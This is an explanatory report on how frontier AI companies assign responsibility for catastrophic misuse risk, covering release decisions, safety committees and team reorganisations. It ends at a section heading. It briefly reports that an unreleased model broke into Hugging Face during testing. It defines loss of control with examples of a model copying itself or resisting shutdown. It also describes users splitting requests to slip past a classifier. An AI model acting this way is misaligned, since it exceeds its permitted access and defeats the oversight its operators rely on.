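# Who is responsible for catastrophic misuse risks inside AI companies

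## What is catastrophic misuse, and what does it mean to own the risk?

Catastrophic misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI model to cause mass death or very large economic damage. The usual examples are a biological weapon and a large cyberattack. How many deaths or how much damage counts as catastrophic varies between companies and between laws. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that would help with such an attack. Someone in each company then has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and someone, not necessarily the same person, has to answer for that decision if it turns out wrong.

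Companies began publishing rules for these decisions in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Such a set of rules, called a safety framework, sets out a developer's policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what must happen when testers find them. Anthropic issued version 1.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that month, and METR's *Published company policies* lists later versions up to 3.4. OpenAI (2023) published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December.

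In May 2024, at a summit on AI safety in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would name the thresholds at which it would find a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commit signatories to develop internal accountability frameworks and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", though that wording does not specify which roles or who should hold them.

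### How misuse differs from other dangers

Catastrophic misuse differs from other AI risks in intent and scale. In an accident, nobody means harm, as when a model tells a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse believes it. In loss of control, the AI system acts against its operators' wishes, for instance by copying itself to outside computers or resisting shutdown. Everyday abuse, such as fraud or harassment, is intentional, but the cases are numerous and each is comparatively small.

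Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, group catastrophic risks into three technical domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber capabilities; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The first two mostly raise concerns about misuse, and the third about loss of control. All of these risks can arise before a model is released. Gomez and colleagues point out that an employee could already misuse the model inside the company, or an attacker could steal it.

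Catastrophic misuse overlaps with both loss of control and ordinary fraud. OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking model autonomy in its 2023 framework: autonomy lets people run large-scale misuse that adapts to countermeasures, and a model needs it to escape its owners' control. On the framework's persuasion scale, a "medium" model would be a significant aid to typical scams, while a "critical" one would be a weapon for controlling nation-states. A fraud analyst and a national-security specialist might both see the same test result as their responsibility, or each might leave it to the other.

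### From dangerous ability to remaining risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. For misuse, a large part of the probability depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. A model that repeats a textbook's account of a pathogen provides no uplift, even if the text looks alarming, because people can already read the textbook.

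OpenAI built its 2023 scale for biological and similar weapons around that comparison. At "low", the model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines. At "medium", it gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. At "high", anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a threat with the model's help, or an expert could develop a new kind of threat. At "critical", someone without even basic training could create a threat with the model's help, an expert could produce something comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or the model could run the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention.

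A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. On this scale, "high" served as one. OpenAI called its own levels speculative and expected to revise them, so a company's report that a model falls just below a threshold deserves some caution. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, or protecting its weights (the numerical parameters) from thieves who could run the model on other computers.

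Residual risk is what remains after the safeguards. OpenAI planned to estimate it by running the same tests on a version of the model without safeguards, fine-tuned for the particular misuse to show the worst case, and on the version with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards. But "medium" on the weapons scale still means real help to experts, so a release under that rule leaves some risk that somebody has to accept. The estimate also depends on how well the safeguards work. Gomez and colleagues note that refusals and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) let a measurable share of harmful cases through. These safeguards do nothing once someone has stolen the weights.

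### Four jobs that share one word

Ziosi and colleagues cover risk management from planning to mitigation, but leave out governance to keep their survey manageable. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) asks who at a company should identify and reduce risks, and sets aside how they should do it.

People use "ownership" for four different jobs. A risk owner in the strict sense manages the risk. This person can change the model, the safeguards or the release date, and answers for the result. Other staff advise the owner and monitor the work. They bring expertise and can object, but they do not decide. A board or other senior body oversees the managers and decides how much risk the company is willing to run. Independent checkers provide assurance by examining whether the whole arrangement works as described and reporting what they find. If a company announces that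 a safety committee "owns" catastrophic risk, it could mean any of these jobs. The difference matters after a bad release, because a committee that only advised can truthfully say that someone else made the decision.

The three-lines model is a standard way to separate these jobs in corporate risk management. Schuett dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators started to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the best-known version. In *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (IIA, 2020), the first line is the people who make and deliver the product, the second is the specialists who support and challenge them on risk, and the third is internal audit. A governing body, usually the board, sits above all three. The table lists these roles alongside the posts Schuett proposes for AI developers.

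| Job | Name in the model | Who would hold it at an AI developer, on Schuett's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the risk | First line | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer |
| Advising and monitoring | Second line | A risk management team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance staff |
| Overseeing | Governing body | The board of directors, with its risk and audit committees |
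| Checking independently | Third line and external assurance providers | An internal audit team under a chief audit executive; outside auditors |

The "lines" are roles rather than departments, and one person may hold both a first-line and a second-line role. But the IIA insists that the first line remains responsible for managing risk, even in regulated banks where the law gives risk officers their own access to the board. It also says that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, and that internal auditors keep their independence by making no management decisions and not vouching for activities they have recently run.

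The IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement on July 8, 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for an accounting firm, Mims (2026) reports that the core structure remains and that the first line still owns the risk. While the update was in draft, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), which represents corporate secretaries and general counsel, warned in a comment letter that overlapping lines can blur who does what. It also asked the IIA to clarify that boards oversee the assurance functions but are not directly responsible for making them effective.

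Schuett's version for AI companies makes the people closest to a model responsible for its risks. Responsibility then passes up through middle managers to a single executive, because splitting it between two or more executives can dilute it. The chief risk officer would be solely accountable for the risk management process, which is different from being accountable for the risk itself. Schuett argues that companies should probably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams. He writes that staff in those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

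In 2023 he found no public sign that any leading developer used the model. Big technology companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected the risks of AI to society. Research labs, among which he then counted OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually had no internal auditors.

The model is popular, but how much it would help is unclear. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

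The critics Schuett cites make a substantial case against the model. Companies have tended to reward first-line managers for profit over caution. Second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge those managers, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of the model, describe the worry about extra layers: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett replies that these shortcomings do not discredit the model as a whole, and that how a company implements it matters most. He may be right, but his reply is hard to test because a defender can blame any failure on poor implementation. It is safer to use the model's terms to ask who does what than to treat the model as a proven remedy.

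### One biological risk, from first worry to monitoring

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is much better at laboratory biology than its predecessor. (The case is invented, and job titles differ between companies.)

The work begins with threat modelling, which means writing down who might do what with the model. For example, a biosecurity specialist might describe a person with one undergraduate biology course who wants to produce a known pathogen and asks the model for advice each time an attempt fails. The specialist is an adviser and doesn't control the model or the launch date. Under Schuett's scheme, the research lead should own the risk as soon as the scenario is written. But the lead may well think the risk belongs to the specialist, because she wrote the scenario.

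Evaluation researchers then turn the scenario into tests. They use a version of the model that does not refuse, and compare what people achieve with it to what they achieve with a search engine. Time is short, so the tests cover written planning questions and leave out the weeks of troubleshooting that worried the specialist. She assumes the researchers tested the troubleshooting, and they assume she was content with the narrower tests. Schuett lists this as one way a risk can end up without an owner, because each team wrongly believes the other is handling it.

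The test result is close to the threshold, so the company adds safeguards. Machine-learning engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Trust-and-safety staff, who enforce the rules of use, set up a classifier, and security engineers protect the model's weights. Each group is responsible for its own safeguard and can show that it works. Some weeks later, a product manager complains that the classifier is blocking university biologists, and an engineer loosens a setting. The change looks like a small product decision, but it raises the residual risk. Nobody repeats the tests, because nobody is responsible for the total risk.

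An executive decides whether to release the model after hearing from an internal safety committee. The committee confirms that the evidence is sound, and the executive takes this to mean that the model is safe. Unless someone records which person accepts the remaining risk and why, the company can release the model without anyone having accepted that risk. Directors could catch the omission, but Schuett observes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. He therefore wants internal auditors to give directors information that does not pass through management.

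After release, trust-and-safety analysts watch the flagged traffic. One of them notices several accounts asking piece by piece for something the classifier would have blocked as a single request. He can close the accounts but cannot withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards, and the research lead has moved on to the next project. The pattern is evidence that the estimate of residual risk was too low, but it is useful only if it reaches someone who can reopen the release decision. OpenAI's 2023 framework provided a path for this by having the team that kept the risk scores update them with observed misuse. Without such a path, the analyst closes the accounts and records the case as everyday abuse.

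Companies of all kinds are bad at passing on this kind of information. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature system for combining what their separate functions know. It is hard to establish whether AI developers do better. Schuett suspects that some incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, stem from risks that nobody owned, but he found no public data on this and calls it speculative. Outside assessors have so far mostly examined particular models and their safeguards, and in 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the decisions and handovers between teams.

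## Who makes the final decision at each company?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a dangerous model and accepts the remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive shared that decision with one other executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, under rules in force until February 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon assigned the decision to councils or senior managers in the frameworks they published in early 2025. The table compares the two most detailed procedures.

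| Job | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report; the framework names no post | Staff write similar reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Advises | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Experts inside and outside the company comment on the reports |
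| Decides | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive picks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receive the decision and the evidence |
| Can reverse the decision | The board | No special procedure; the board keeps its ordinary authority over the chief executive |

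### OpenAI: the route to a decision

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated tests. Before testing, staff set the scores that would suggest a model has reached a capability threshold. After testing, they put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The framework does not specify which team must write the report. This matters now because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

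The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for more evidence, which might come from outside evaluators or from laboratory studies with human participants. In the invented biology case above, someone could have asked at this point for the missing tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each to particular safeguards, show how well the safeguards work and estimate the residual risk. They should also mention any notable limitations in the evidence. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI expects the SAG to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still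 reducing the risk.

The SAG itself approves the threat models and decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear. The second power is significant because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report. But the SAG can only make recommendations about whether to release a model.

### What Appendix B gives the chief executive

Appendix B of OpenAI's framework gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. These decisions include whether to deploy a model and whether to accept its residual risk. The same person also provides the resources for carrying out the framework. OpenAI therefore avoids the gap in the invented case, where nobody had to accept the risk.

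The appendix doesn't limit who the delegate can be. The chief executive could choose the head of safety or the head of product, and those two might weigh the same report differently.

OpenAI Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a majority of members cannot force a recommendation the chair opposes. A member who objects to a launch has to raise the objection with Leadership, which also decides whether to reappoint her. The rules offer members little protection if they speak up, though this doesn't show that they hold back.

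OpenAI also states that the SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out the debate. Leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI doesn't limit this to emergencies or to cases where the SAG has missed a deadline. The rule therefore does more than stop the SAG from delaying a launch indefinitely, which would be reasonable.

Internal records provide a partial check. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would therefore risk colleagues finding out. OpenAI also promises to explain major deployments publicly, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation or disclose that Leadership rejected it.

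OpenAI also has a fast track for the rare case in which a severe risk develops quickly, for example because staff learn something new about a model's safety. Staff can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair should coordinate with Leadership on any immediate response. The fast track shortens the review but doesn't change who makes the final decision. OpenAI sets no deadline in hours or days, and doesn't say who takes over if the chief executive and the delegate are both unavailable.

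### What OpenAI's directors can do

Under Appendix B, the SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports and information from Leadership. The board, not the committee, may reverse a decision or order a different course. The appendix doesn't require Leadership to wait for the board before a launch, so the board could reverse a decision after the model is already in use. OpenAI could then close access to the model, but it couldn't undo any help the model had already given an attacker.

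Other commitments give the SSC more power. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. When the company restructured in October 2025, its terms with the attorney general of Delaware also gave the committee authority to halt a release, even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. These powers amount to a veto, but the chief executive's decision stands unless the directors use it. To use it well, they need good information before the launch, and most of what they hear comes from the managers they oversee.

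OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets laws in California and the European Union. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees risk for EU purposes. For details of deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B. The framework names no individual as the owner of biological or cyber risk, which leaves responsibility with a legal entity and, behind it, the chief executive.

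The two frameworks also use different thresholds for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A plausible attack that kills 200 people falls under only the newer framework. For such a risk, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might invalidate that justification, drawing on the SAG's recommendations where available and appropriate. OpenAI does not say who must sign the justification.

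Changes to the rules are handled slightly differently. Those who can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework include the SAG, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process, and material updates go to the SSC and the Irish board for oversight. For the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the decision then follows the usual procedure. In practice, this lets the chief executive change the framework that limits their own decisions, though the board can reverse the change.

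### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the announcement came after OpenAI found that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

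OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the model as critical under the existing framework and linked to the 2025 update. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include no replacement. Appendix B therefore still appears to govern these decisions.

OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework before it had a critical model and expected to update it before reaching that level. Appendix B has no separate procedure for critical models, so the person who can accept the residual risk of a model that helps novices make known biological weapons can also accept the risk of one that finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. A company might reasonably want a second person to sign off on the more dangerous model.

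The most concrete change Constantin reports is new monitoring, which raises computing costs by about 20% and is now mandatory for the most capable training runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. So someone had made an important judgement about risk well before any decision about release reached the chief executive.

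Review at earlier stages would help with that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage, with the SSC overseeing the process. But it says only that the SAG may conduct a review, which is weaker than the promise in Appendix B that the SAG will review the evidence for every deployment the framework covers.

### Anthropic: two signatures and a trust

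Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists the post among the procedural commitments that Anthropic kept throughout the 2.x versions. Under version 2.2, the officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, oversaw the policy's implementation, interpreted it in unclear cases and told the board about serious breaches. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had stayed below a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate.

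This gave the officer more power than OpenAI's SAG has, because the officer could hold up a launch by refusing approval, while the SAG only gives advice, which can be ignored. How well the officer's approval works as a check depends on who holds the post. In October 2024, Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He understands the models and has the standing to disagree with the chief executive. But he is also a senior leader of the research whose results he has to judge, and as a founder he has a financial interest in the company's success. He therefore holds first-line and second-line roles at once, which makes his approval a poor substitute for an independent check.

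Version 2.2 required the two executives to share any decision to proceed, along with the evidence, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it. Anthropic created the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, so that people other than investors would choose some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority of them. The trustees could see and question the decision, and the company consulted them on changes to the policy, but the policy did not let them block a release. If they strongly disagreed, their main recourse was to choose different directors, which is slow compared with a product launch.

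Anthropic (2026) replaced these rules with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The latest text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and includes a section on governance and rules on how external reviewers are chosen, when they review and what they can access. These reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning, but that does not give them power over the release.

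Version 3.0 also changed how much decision-makers could rely on a fixed rule. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

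A firm rule helps an officer who wants to stop a launch more than discretion does, because the officer can point to the policy and the chief executive has to explain why it doesn't apply. With discretion, the officer has to win the argument each time, possibly while a competitor is about to release something similar. Who makes the decision therefore matters more under version 3 than it did under the first policy.

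Employees can also report concerns. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. One weakness was that the officer might have approved the decision they were reporting. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

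### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers have given less detail about which individuals are responsible. The descriptions here come from their 2025 frameworks, and companies revise these documents often.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, when a model reached an early-warning level for a dangerous capability, the company would prepare a response plan for approval by an appropriate governance body, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The company would make the model generally available only after such a body had found its safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) adequate. On paper, a council that must approve a release has more power than a committee that advises on it. But because the framework listed several possible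 councils, an outsider cannot tell which one would decide in a given case or which executive would be accountable for a mistake.

Microsoft gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Staff would send them the test results and a recommendation arguing that the safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The company's general board oversight and internal audit also covered the framework, an advantage over research labs without internal auditors.

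At Meta, a group of reviewers from several disciplines would examine the remaining risk, and a leadership team would then approve the release, ask for more information or require further safeguards. Amazon was more specific about who would be told if a model exceeded a critical threshold. The testing team would report it to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. This list usefully includes a security executive who does not run the model team. Senior leadership would then review the safeguards when deciding whether to release the model.

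xAI came closest to the strict meaning of ownership. It stated in 2025 that it intended to designate risk owners, for example one for weapons of mass destruction and another for cyber risks, who would be responsible for reducing those risks. This is the kind of assignment that is missing from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. As published, though, it was an intention without names attached. A risk owner also needs the authority to change a model or delay its release, and a title does not confer that.

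### Should the chief executive have the last word?

The main argument for a single decision-maker is accountability, and this is why Schuett wants final responsibility to rest with one executive. If OpenAI releases a model that helps someone carry out an attack, Appendix B shows who accepted the risk, or at least who chose the person who did. When two people must sign off, each can assume that the other has looked more closely.

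Speed, the other common argument, supports giving one executive sole control over releases only when the delay itself does harm. This happens particularly in cybersecurity, for example when defenders need a new model to find software flaws before attackers do, but most launches aren't like this. In an emergency, a company usually needs to stop something quickly, by withdrawing a model or cutting off access. One executive can have the power to do that alone even if two people must agree to a release.

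A veto can also make a company too cautious. Someone whose only job is to prevent disasters gets blamed for allowing a bad release but gets little blame for blocking a useful product. OpenAI's rule against filibusters addresses a version of this problem, in which advisers can delay a release without rejecting it by repeatedly asking for more tests.

The argument for giving someone other than the chief executive a veto is that the chief executive has a conflict of interest. The same person is responsible for revenue, investor relations and keeping up with competitors. A delay hurts all three, while its benefit, a prevented attack, is invisible. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's statement that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, as thezvi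 notes, which will add shareholders with their own expectations.

The September pause also supports the other side, because it shows that a company whose chief executive has the last word can accept a commercial loss for safety. One pause is weak evidence of how often that happens. California's attorney general takes a much less charitable view of OpenAI, alleging in a November 2026 lawsuit that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that allegation yet.

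The conflict is sharpest when another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its own safeguards in that case, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but Appendix B has no special procedure for this decision, so it falls to the chief executive, who has the most to gain from concluding that the conditions are met.

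Releasing a model that enables a mass-casualty attack is a much worse mistake than delaying a release unnecessarily, because a company can end the delay the following week but cannot undo the attack. This is a reason to give someone other than the chief executive the power to delay a release, even if that person is sometimes wrong. It does not justify an unlimited veto, because a long delay has real drawbacks and does little good if a competitor releases an equivalent model in the meantime.

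A time-limited hold would keep most of the advantages of both designs. The chief executive would still decide and answer for the result, but a safety officer could suspend a release for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, within which the board would have to settle the disagreement. The officer would need to be someone whom only the board could appoint or dismiss, and whose pay did not depend on the launch. OpenAI's SAG fails the first condition because the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members each year. Anthropic's officer had the power to refuse under version 2.2, but it is hard to call a founder with a large stake in the company free of commercial interest.

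## Which teams do the daily work, and should they be one team?

Before an executive can decide on a release, staff in several teams have to work out how people might misuse the model, test it and build the safeguards. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, briefly describes who did what. The table matches that description to the six main kinds of work.

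| Work | What it involves | Who did it at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Working out who might misuse a model, and how | Preparedness team |
| Capability testing | Measuring dangerous abilities and forecasting the next model's | Preparedness team, with help from outside testers |
| Safeguard engineering | Making models refuse dangerous requests and behave reliably | Safety and alignment research teams |
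| Usage policy and enforcement | Writing rules for users, monitoring use and acting against people who break the rules | Platform safety teams |
| Threat intelligence | Investigating organised abusers and sharing the findings with governments and other companies | OpenAI specified no team |
| Security | Protecting model weights and research systems from outsiders and insiders | OpenAI specified no team |

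The third row is partly an inference, because OpenAI said its safety and alignment researchers made models safe and robust but did not assign particular safeguards to them. Some safeguards need several teams. For instance, to restrict a dangerous ability to trusted users, people have to write the rule for who counts as trusted, build the access controls, and notice when a trusted user shares an account.

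Threat modellers imagine attacks that may never have happened, while threat-intelligence investigators study people who are already abusing the product. In 2024, for example, OpenAI published investigations of state-affiliated hackers and of covert influence campaigns, one of them Iranian. Such findings can correct the modellers' guesses about what attackers want and how they phrase their requests.

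OpenAI expected its platform safety teams to pass what they learned back to the "upstream" safety teams. The analyst in the invented biology case needed this handover when he noticed several accounts asking for a dangerous answer piece by piece. OpenAI did not explain in the update how the handover would work or who had to respond to it.

Other developers have to do the same work but may divide it among teams differently. OpenAI is a useful case because it has reorganised this work several times, and journalists have covered each change.

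### The Preparedness team from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Madry was also an original member of the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete.

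Two months later OpenAI moved Madry to other work. Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* described the new job as a bigger role in the research organisation and said that the researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work. Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* reported chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the executives Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the team in the meantime. Weng left the company that November. A former senior employee told Lovely that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there who was "empowered at all". If that is right, the team's influence had depended heavily on his standing.

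In April 2025 Lovely reported that Candela had stepped down some weeks earlier. Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI told Lovely that it had recently put all safety governance under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with separate attention to capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI said this sixteen months before the Financial Times reported that it had broken up the preparedness team.

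OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on the day Lovely's report appeared. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but criticised the company for quietly dropping a promise to test models fine-tuned for risky fields such as bioengineering. A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices remained rigorous. A team with only days to test will probably miss problems it could have found in months, whoever its members report to.

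Another former employee told Lovely that even people inside the company struggled to learn about its safety procedures. This person could not work out which promises the company had made, whether it had kept them or which staff were working on them. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes the gaps between teams that Schuett warned about.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. Altman asked for applicants who could help defenders use advanced cyber capabilities while keeping those capabilities from attackers, and who could work out how to release biological capabilities (Fortune, 2025). The base salary was up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

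Dylan Scandinaro got the job in February 2026. He had spent less than a year on Anthropic's technical staff, after nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind. In Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, Altman says he and Scandinaro would work closely together on changes "across our entire company", which suggests that Altman wanted a strong central head. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* points out that the appointment came at about the time OpenAI disclosed that a new coding model had received a "high" cybersecurity rating.

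### What changed in July 2026

OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president in July 2026, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's subjects, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring, saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (quoted in Calcalist, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

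OpenAI then denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told several outlets that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Engadget apologised for its first version and retitled the story *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The Next Web added a correction above its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but left the text unchanged and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

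The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both report that different senior people lead on biological and cyber risks. Neither reports that OpenAI has abandoned the work, and The Next Web adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists and how much of it changed.

Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness, a role he held for about five months, according to Engadget. The evidence is second-hand: Engadget "understands" that he has left the role and that this is the only change to the team. He stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own more capable successors. OpenAI's statement named no successor, though Jain may have taken over the job in practice. This leaves it unclear who can use the role's power under the company's Frontier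 Governance Framework of May 2026, which lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it.

Evidence from the autumn does not show whether the team survived. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, online in mid-October, describes a Preparedness team that measures capabilities, keeps safeguards on track and maintains the company's framework. But companies often leave old wording in job advertisements. The job also concerns loss of control, so the advertisement shows little about who handles biological or cyber misuse.

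Madry, who had left OpenAI in May, announced in October that he was coming back. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said he had asked Madry to work with him on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy. According to Infobae, neither man specified a formal post, so Madry's return doesn't show that Preparedness has a head again.

The Financial Times and OpenAI could both be telling the truth if by "team" the newspaper means a group with its own head and staff who work mainly for it, while OpenAI means specialists in different places who share a framework and a senior manager. For misuse, the name matters less than whether somebody below the chief executive still looks at all the dangerous abilities together and can insist on more testing.

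Jain could be that person. Her position also counts against the claim in The Next Web's original article that decisions about these risks now rest with people inside the teams that ship the product. Subject leaders who report to a head of safety have some distance from product managers, even if they sit beside those managers every day. How much distance depends on Jain's manager, whom OpenAI did not identify in its statement. If she reports to the vice-president who runs the merged organisation, the head of safety answers to someone who is also responsible for research. That would matter more for independence than whether the Preparedness team kept its name.

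### The case for one team

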